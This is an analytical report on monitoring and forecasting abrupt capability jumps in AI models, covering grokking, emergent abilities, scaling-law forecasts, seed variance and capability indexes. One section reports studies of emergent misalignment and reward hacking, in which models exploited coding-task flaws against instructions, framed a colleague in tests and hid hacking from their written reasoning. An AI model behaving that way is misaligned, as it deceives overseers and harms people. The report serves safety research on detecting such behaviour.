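The way reinforcement learning works can produce sudden gains. In the common method used in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model attempts each task several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that task. Once a few attempts succeed, training makes further successes more likely, which gives the model more to learn from.

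Sun and colleagues created programming puzzles in a notation that no model could have seen before. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding it only for complete solutions produced no improvement, so the researchers first gave partial credit, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. When they trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls, its success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. On a harder puzzle family its success rate stayed at zero, so a long plateau does not guarantee a jump.

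*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically. When a model trains on tasks of mixed difficulty and the next level is much harder than the last, the model earns almost no reward on the harder tasks for a long time and then masters them quickly.

A plateau like this may hide steady growth. Suppose the success rate rises tenfold every 100 steps. Starting from 0.001%, it takes 300 steps to reach 1% and only 200 more to reach 100%. This looks like a jump on an ordinary chart, but on a logarithmic one it is a straight line, which a developer could extend. Sun and colleagues reported that the rate stayed below 1%, which leaves open whether it was growing this way.

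If a model succeeds at a rate of p, a developer needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At a rate of 0.01%, that is 30,000 attempts. Each training step in the puzzle experiment produced 768 attempts, so the log of 39 steps would be enough, with no extra computation. In a broader training run where those puzzles made up 2% of the tasks, the developer would need almost 2,000 steps. In that run, the jump from 0 to 100% on the puzzles would add only two points to the average score. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks and recommend tracking the hardest tasks separately.

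### Abrupt changes in behavior during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its capabilities. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that this happens in a sharp transition, which was also visible in the model's weights.

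In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning it on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment rose sharply during the first phase. Just 40 examples of safe advice brought it down, and it stayed low in the third phase. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, much of the rapid recovery disappeared and the third phase made the model misaligned again.

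The warning signal in the weights was also unreliable. Rao and colleagues tracked the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights. An abrupt turn in that direction is supposed to mark the transition. They saw a turn at step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, although the model's behavior changed in those phases too.

The underlying change may be gradual in any case. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters and found that in most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as training loss fell. Scoring can make such a change look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. If ratings fell steadily from 90 to 20, the count would stay near zero for most of the decline and then climb quickly. The same problem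 affects claims that abilities emerge suddenly as models get larger.

Reinforcement learning can lead to misalignment through reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models of up to 120 billion parameters on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. When the instructions described the flaws and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to exploit them under most training settings. Wider misalignment followed much less consistently. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained twice with only the random seed changed, and it framed a colleague in 65% of tests after one run and 39% after the other. A rising rate of reward hacking is worth logging, but it does not reliably predict how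 a model will behave elsewhere. Reading a model's written reasoning only sometimes reveals the hacking, since in some runs a 32-billion-parameter model hacked without mentioning it.

OpenAI has suggested looking inside the model instead. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with a misaligned persona, and could make a model more or less aligned by changing the pattern's strength. The company said this could lead to an early warning system during training. Like the measures for modular addition, the pattern was identified by studying models that had already changed.

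### What a training-run monitor could log

| Signal | Notice before the jump | Cost | When researchers could choose it | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | About 8,000 epochs for excluded loss | Scores for every possible input | After analyzing the finished network | One-layer transformer |
| Previous-token score | About 16% of the time to the jump | Low; one consumer graphics card ran the whole project | Before each new run, as earlier work had identified the component | Two layers for forecasts; about 1 billion parameters for the order of events |
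| Entropy of internal activity | Up to 1,000 steps once close to the threshold | 8 milliseconds in a small model | In advance, but on tasks already known to grok | Width of 128 |
| Local learning coefficient | None shown | Many loss calculations per checkpoint | Applied after the run | Small transformers |
| Similarity of expert routes | None shown | Almost nothing | Applied to a completed run | 7 billion parameters |
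| Rare successes in reinforcement learning | Untested | Nothing beyond the training log | Before the run, given suitable tasks | 4 billion parameters, for the jump itself |
| Turn in the direction of weight updates | Inconsistent | Very low | After an earlier study reported it | 14 billion parameters |

None of these studies tested its signal on a frontier training run. The previous-token score has the best forecasting record, but it predicts an ability that every modern language model acquires early in training and that poses no danger in itself.

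A developer could still log a lot at each checkpoint. The number of successes and attempts on each family of dangerous tasks is simple to record and probably the most useful. The log could also include the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions, the rate of reward hacking, scores for any known precursor, and the internal measures that take little compute. It should record every change to the learning rate, batch size or data, since Howe's results show that such changes can shift the timing of a jump. Logging should continue after an ability appears because the ability may not last. For example, the smallest Pythia model's induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

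An alarm also needs a definition that noise can't easily trigger. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires its signal to exceed both ten times its early baseline and a fixed minimum. The minimum keeps small fluctuations from triggering the alarm when the baseline is near zero. Stricter thresholds delay the alarm. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), which tests a grokking alarm on 17 new runs, requires lead time to be reported together with the false-alarm rate. Monitoring many signals at once produces more false alarms.

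Checkpoints must be close enough together to detect the warning before the jump. If the warning appears 84% of the way to the jump, a checkpoint is certain to fall between the two only if each checkpoint comes less than 19% later in training than the last. Testing after every doubling would catch the warning about a quarter of the time (ln 1.19/ln 2), and testing after every fourfold increase, the interval in Anthropic's original policy, would catch it about one time in eight.

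Even a log with frequent measurements would miss some jumps. It would not reveal a capability that has no known precursor and no test, and a capability that appears only when users add new tools would not show up during the run at all. Developers can also miss a behavior that is already present when they test a model. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. It has since added tests for those behaviors, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

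## Jumps between model sizes and how well they can be forecast

Signals from inside a training run appear only after the run has started. If a developer could forecast a large model's abilities from smaller ones, it would know what to expect before training began and could still change the plan or build safeguards first. A jump rule needs such a forecast anyway.

Pretraining loss is easy to forecast because it falls regularly as models grow. Researchers have followed this trend across more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. Scores on particular tasks change much less regularly.

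### The claim of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than random guessing but larger ones did far better. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict them. They measured size mainly in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training took.

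| Task | Model in which the ability appeared | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

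These thresholds differ between model families. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds.

The last row of the table shows that a flat trend can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM had broadly the same design but succeeded with roughly ten times the compute of a smaller PaLM model that had failed. There is no PaLM result between those two, so it is unclear whether the ability appeared suddenly or improved steadily between them.

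Wei and colleagues also cautioned that many of the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers, which could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answer, which fell even among models that scored no better than chance. They considered the scoring an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers to credit.

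### How a metric can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that doubt into a general explanation. A model writes its answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time. Suppose its loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

ℓ = (N/c)^α, with α negative and c a constant

The probability of getting a single token right is then p = e^(−ℓ), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has n tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, the probability that the whole answer is right is

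p^n = e^(−nℓ)

For a 20-token answer this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The slope of p^20 is 20p^19, so one more percentage point of accuracy per token adds 0.3 points to the full score when p is 0.80 and 7.5 points when p is 0.95. The right-hand column comes from the same answers and falls in a straight line as p rises.

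Developers can predict a jump of this kind if they can predict the loss ℓ. When ℓ halves, the full score rises to its square root, so starting from p = 0.80, three successive halvings raise the score from 1% to 11%, then 33%, then 57%. A developer who tracked only the full score would see it stay near zero and then rise sharply.

Small tests make the surge look sharper, because a model with a low true score can get every question wrong and appear to lack the ability altogether. On a test of 100 questions, this happens about three times in ten for a model with a true score of 1.2%, and more than nine times in ten at p = 0.70, where the true score is 0.08%.

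Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false. A model that mishandles carrying, for example, will get several digits of a sum wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, the model gets more whole answers right than p^n predicts from its average accuracy per token. The general shape still matched their results from four GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters, tested on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Scores jumped between model sizes when only fully correct answers counted, but scores for the same answers improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted how many tokens needed correcting. Using extra test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

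They also found that on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, two of the 39 preferred metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labeled emergent. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The GPT-3 experiment changed only the scoring and kept the answers fixed. The BIG-Bench count is weaker evidence because those two metrics may suit the kinds of task on which abilities emerge.

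### When the abrupt measure is the relevant one

A metric that jumps abruptly can still be valid when another metric of the same ability improves smoothly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the measure of most interest to policymakers may itself be discontinuous. For example, a break-in to a computer network might take 20 steps, with any mistake exposing the intruder. If a model's reliability per step, the smooth measure, rises nine points from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the break-in rises almost sevenfold, from 12% to 82%.

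Whether harm requires 20 successes in a row depends on the task. If an attacker can retry a failed step once without being noticed, a model that is right 80% of the time gets through each step with probability 0.96 and completes all 20 with probability 44%. With two retries per step, that rises to 85%. In a test that allows only one attempt per step, the same model would complete all 20 just 1% of the time. The abrupt metric can therefore also understate danger if the people misusing the model are patient and failure has few consequences for them.

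Accuracy per step is therefore better for extrapolating, while the chance of finishing the whole task, with realistic retries, is better for comparing with a danger threshold. A safety buffer that looks wide in full-task scores can be narrow in accuracy per step. On the break-in, for example, the gap between 12% and 36% corresponds to only five percentage points of accuracy per step.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

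Some jumps persist even when researchers change the metric. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

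On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tracked a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and it turned upward at the same point. The Brier score, another continuous measure, is the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. It improved earlier, but before the turning point it got no better than 0.75, which a model can score without any knowledge by giving each of four options a probability of one quarter.

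The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps and not others.

Pretraining loss helps a forecaster only once someone knows the turning point, the loss at which performance starts to improve. Ordinary scaling laws indicate how large a model must be to reach a loss of 2.2, but they don't identify 2.2 as the turning point. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and all 28 stayed near chance on the four hard sets. Anyone extrapolating from those models alone would have predicted no progress. The 2.2 threshold also doesn't transfer to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

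After the turning point, scores rose gradually as loss kept falling. This is more reassuring, because a developer testing at close intervals would have seen early progress well before the models became good at the task.

### Why test scores are hard to extrapolate

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the nearest wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct option has doubled.

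The researchers measured this effect question by question on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the available options added up to one, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's apparent jumps in the 2023 work, did not restore it, so a continuous metric can still be hard to predict.

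Downstream scaling laws are formulas that predict test scores from compute or pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project to see how often such formulas fit. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed a predictable line. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to follow, or showed no trend.

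Small changes in method also mattered. The text used to measure loss could change which of two training datasets looked better for a task. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices, among other differences.

The 39% figure probably understates how many tasks can be forecast, because Lourie and colleagues counted only tasks that fit a straight line after a simple transformation. They counted an S-shaped rise as a failure, even though a more flexible formula might capture it. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple power laws when researchers control the training conditions. But a developer can't know in advance that a new and dangerous ability will follow a predictable pattern.

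Average scores across many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. The researchers who produced the 46-task data had found that combining dozens of benchmarks gave a much clearer trend. A capability index is such an average, so it can match its forecast even while one hazardous skill it covers jumps.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Abilities that no existing model has are the hardest to forecast. Snell and colleagues studied this problem by fine-tuning small models on the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They measured this shift for several amounts of data, then extrapolated to almost none.

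In their formula, a model scores at a floor B until its pretraining loss L falls below a turning point E, and then improves in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

They fitted the constants using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then compared the predicted turning point with the observed one in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the observed point. They also left out the more capable checkpoints to test how early they could have made a successful prediction. They could have done so with about two to four times less compute than the first model with the ability had needed.

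That margin of 0.1 nats covers a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a difficult programming benchmark that Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, almost never solved. They predicted that the ability would appear after loss fell another 0.15 nats, which they estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), more than four times as large. At that rate, a drop of 0.1 nats takes a model two to three times as large. Many of their errors on the four benchmarks were much smaller than the margin, but a forecast that barely fell within it could have an error nearly as large as the drop in loss being forecast.

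*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that extrapolates much further. It makes a benchmark easier by giving the model a continuously adjustable amount of help, either by showing the first part of a worked solution or by showing the whole solution with some words hidden. With this help, small models that otherwise fail every problem begin to solve some. On GSM8K, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 2% without hints. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with more than 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored over 7%.

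More help turned out to have much the same effect as more compute. The researchers could therefore describe both with one S-shaped curve σ:

score ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, and H is the amount of help. The full version of the curve adds a floor and a ceiling. The curve is fitted to small models at every level of help, then used to forecast the large model's result by setting H to zero and C to the large model's value.

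The best test of the method used Delphi, a series of models that differ in size but share one training recipe. A second model that had seen the solution helped each tested model by influencing every token it wrote. Using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOPs, the method predicted the GSM8K score of a 10^23 FLOP model, which was 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. A standard curve fitted to the unhelped scores of the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

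Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method failed worst when the small models all scored near zero, because such scores barely constrain the curve. It predicted from the two smallest Qwen2.5 models that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly every problem in a mathematics competition, but that version solved 12%. The forecast with hints from the same two models was off by 3 points.

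The forecasts were of results that the researchers could already look up. The main comparison also leaves out families in which no model solved a problem, so it gives little indication of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Hints also require worked solutions, which a developer could write for a mathematics test. For a novel cyberattack or a new pathogen, the developer may have no correct solution to reveal, or may not want to write one down.

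van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. They have not tried this, or any safety test. It could save a lot of money, since they put the cost of a single attempt at one demanding cybersecurity exercise at $3,000 to $5,000. In their experiments on seven weak models, which solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of competition problems, one attempt per problem with a hint ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without.

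### Luck in training

The Delphi forecast depended on repeated training runs. The researchers trained most of the smaller models three times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Over nine choices of which small models to use, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when the forecast used a single run at each size.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show why a single training run can mislead. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one. On a counting task with the same data and settings, scores rose steadily with model size for one seed but jumped suddenly for another.

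The split also appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of Qwen2.5 with 80 different seeds and continued its training on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero with some seeds, because it had not learned the answer format, and at the guessing level of 25% or better with others. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format every time. The two groups remained visible when the researchers measured loss, so scoring alone did not create them.

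On this account, both sides of the argument about emergence are partly right. An individual model either learns the skill or doesn't, with a real gap between the two outcomes, but the chance of learning it changes smoothly with size. In the addition experiments, that chance rose gradually, even at sizes where the most common result jumped from failure to success. Some runs succeeded in models much smaller than those in which success became typical.

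Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also found that chance affects when a capability appears. They studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run at the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run.

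They also identified a cause. Each jump coincided with the model learning which parts of the text to attend to, much as happens when induction heads form. When they copied those attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained much of the ability.

A developer that trains one model at each size can easily miss an ability that models of that size can learn. If 30% of runs at some size would learn it, a single run misses it 70% of the time, and it takes nine runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Developers can afford nine runs of a small model, but not of the largest ones. Nobody knows how much seeds matter at the frontier, because developers don't repeat those runs. Larger models learned the tasks in these experiments more reliably, but whether a frontier model learns a skill barely within its reach may still depend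 on luck.

### How far ahead, and what a surprise would mean

The table converts each forecast's range into calendar time, assuming effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration. If it grew 81-fold a year, the times would halve.

| Method and test | Range in compute | Equivalent time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, MMLU | 4.3× | 8 months | Within 0.1 nats |
| Fine-tuning, GSM8K | 3.9× | 7 months | Within 0.1 nats |
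| Fine-tuning, CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3× | 4.5 months | Within 0.1 nats |
| Fine-tuning, CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 3.5 months | Within 0.1 nats |
| Standard curve, GSM8K | 10× | 13 months | 12 points |
| Standard curve, GSM8K | 1,000× | 38 months | 13 points |
| Hints with a helper model, GSM8K | 1,000× | 38 months | Within 3 points |

The 38-month figure is mostly theoretical, because no developer keeps the same training recipe for three years. In practice, such a range would save money, because a series of small models using a thousandth of the compute could show what a planned run is likely to produce before the developer commits to it. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had already made forecasts across a thousandfold range of compute for GPT-4, but for abilities that smaller models had begun to show. For abilities that smaller models lack entirely, the evidence comes from school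 mathematics, exam questions and similar tests with known answers. No published forecast of this kind covers a dangerous capability in a frontier model.

A jump rule fires when a score exceeds its forecast by a set margin, and whether it fires can depend more on the forecasting method than on the model. With a margin of 10 points, the largest Delphi model would have triggered the rule under the standard curve, which it exceeded by 13 points, but not under the forecast made with hints. A forecast can also be so high, like the one for Qwen2.5, that no score could trigger the rule. Developers should fix the method, the metric and the margin before the run, preferably after checking them on an earlier generation of models.

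Variation between random seeds can make a trigger's threshold impossible to reach. If half the runs at some model size score 0 and half score 80, the average is 40 and the standard deviation is also 40. With a forecast of 40, a rule that triggers at three standard deviations above the forecast would require a score of 160, but the maximum is 100. For such tasks, it makes more sense to estimate the chance that a run will succeed and treat any success as an alarm if that chance was low.

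Better forecasting also creates a gap in the rule. If a developer correctly predicts that its next model will go from 2% to 26% on a dangerous task, the model matches the forecast and doesn't trigger the rule, even though the increase is just as large as an unforeseen one. Because a jump rule detects surprise, it needs a second rule that applies the level trigger to the forecast and requires safeguards as soon as the predicted score crosses the threshold. When all the smaller models score zero and no method gives a usable forecast, the developer should record the next model's score as unknown. Entering zero would be a guess, and the history of Word in Context shows that such a guess can be wrong.

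Most of these forecasts also concern pretraining, but a frontier model gains many of its skills afterward. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites recent work in which models trained with similar compute differed widely after post-training. A developer would need a second forecast for that stage, and the sudden gains in reinforcement learning suggest it would be harder to make. Outsiders can make neither forecast for a company's next model because they have no access to small models trained with the company's recipe. They must rely on the models that companies release.

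## Measuring acceleration across frontier models

Outsiders can measure how fast capability grows by comparing models by release date, but few tests stay useful for long enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its much later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. In each case, the test would show no difference between the two models. A capability index avoids this problem by linking many benchmarks into a single scale.

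### How the index links benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted their method from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark's slope is steep when its tasks are about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to difficult. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

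The gaps matter less because some models were tested on both easy and hard benchmarks, which puts the other models on a common scale. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, so its capability is 0. A middling model scores 88% on that benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on a hard benchmark with the same slope, so the hard benchmark's difficulty must be 4. If a new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 4, four units above the old model, even though the two share no benchmark.

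The scale has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. Rates in points per year therefore can't be compared between indexes, but the ratio of two rates on the same index can be, because the choice of zero doesn't affect a rate and the unit cancels in the division.

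The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is about 13 points a year on Epoch's published scale, based on the 0.84-unit gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The choice of benchmarks determines how much each one counts toward the number. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would make it count about twice as much.

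### Too few hard benchmarks

In the example above, the new model's position depends on the middling model's 12% score on the hard benchmark. If that score had been 2%, the benchmark's difficulty would be 5.9, and if it had been 1%, the difficulty would be 6.6. That one-point change would move the new model by 0.7 units, more than a year of frontier progress. Near 50%, a one-point change would move it by only 0.04 units.

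New benchmarks usually start in this uncertain region, because hardly any model does well on them. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones. The curve is equally flat near 100%, where a model that has almost mastered a test scores about the same as one that could do far more. Errors in the answer key make this worse, because if 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%.

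Benchmarks give a precise estimate of a model's capability only when its scores are middling, and the best models have few such scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a separate index to track what AI costs for a given quality, also finds that measurement error varies widely between models. It links old and new models only through benchmarks that still separate the recent ones. It also adjusts its least certain estimates toward the average for models that came onto the market in the same month. This adjustment is reasonable for estimating prices, but a trigger meant to detect jumps in capability should avoid it because it would shrink real jumps along with the noise.

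### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, introduced a way to test for acceleration with such an index. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index from about 300 models, most of them in Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's because few models had scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks.

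Anthropic then took the highest-scoring configuration of each Claude model, dropped every model that had not advanced the company's frontier, and plotted the rest by date. It picked one model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 1 means progress is steady, and 2 means its speed has doubled. Anthropic repeated the calculation with each of the three previous models as the breakpoint.

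Anthropic also ran ablations, removing families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculating the ratio. It then ran a walk-forward check, refitting the whole index at each earlier release date with only the data available then. This tested whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend on the day it came out, in which case the break at Mythos Preview would have meant little. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

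The ratio ranged from 1.86 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, to 4.3 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all the spread comes from the later ones. The 67.4 slope is based on just two models, released two months apart. Over such a short period, raising Mythos Preview's score by one point adds about 6 points a year to the slope and almost 0.4 to the ratio. Anthropic later gave that score a 95% interval 6.7 points wide, which alone corresponds to a range of about 2.5 in the ratio.

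A rule that fires when progress doubles would therefore have fired with one breakpoint and not with another. The baseline is uncertain too. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and fitted a single line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. With that baseline and the same later slope, even the lowest ratio would have been 2.1 instead of 1.86. Ho and colleagues use a computer to find the best-fitting breakpoint. This removes one judgment call but can't make up for having so few models after the break.

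### A lead of five months

The distance from the old trend line is easier to interpret than the ratio. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which rises 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Mythos Preview gained about six months of progress in two months, a lead of four months.

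Release dates add some uncertainty to these figures. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Dating the model from the start of internal use would add 1.6 points to its lead, but the earlier models were also used internally before release, and the trend line doesn't account for that.

Later models could show whether this was a one-time jump or the start of an acceleration, in which scores would keep moving further above the old trend line. The readings below are all on Anthropic's index, in order of release. Anthropic refits the whole index for each new model, so older scores change.

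| Model | Score near release | 95% interval | Benchmarks used | September 2026 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (June refit) | 156.2–162.8 | – | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | – | 11 | – |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 67 | 159.5 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 40 | 160.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 46 | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 came out in June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview. At the old slope, the frontier would have risen by about 2.3 points in that time, and it rose by 2.4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next. The result does count against the steepest reading, growth of 67 points a year, which would have put Mythos 5 above 170. But a doubled slope would have put it at about 163.6, well within its error bars.

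Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, called the jump a one-time event that shifted the whole trend line upward. On the September refit, the gain since Mythos 5 was 2.5 points, slightly less than the 3.1 that the old slope predicts. The refit is essential here because a reader who compared the scores in each model's own system card would see a gain of only 0.7 points in twelve weeks and might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

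The rule about counting only frontier models also affects the result. Without it, every small, cheap model would lower the trend line. But the rule excluded Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the two models whose scores stayed on the old trend. Anthropic noted that adding Opus 4.8 left the ratios unchanged because of this exclusion. Opus 5 then received the highest score so far, but Anthropic left it out as well because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. By September the company was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier. Leaving it out was defensible, but a binding trigger would need a threshold, set in advance, for how large a lead puts a model on the frontier.

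Todd thinks the most plausible explanations for the jump are chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing size at that rate. If compute explains the jump, the smaller Opus models should have stayed on the old line. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did, but Opus 5 scored above it, and Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive. Two months after the September card, METR used the same index to estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year.

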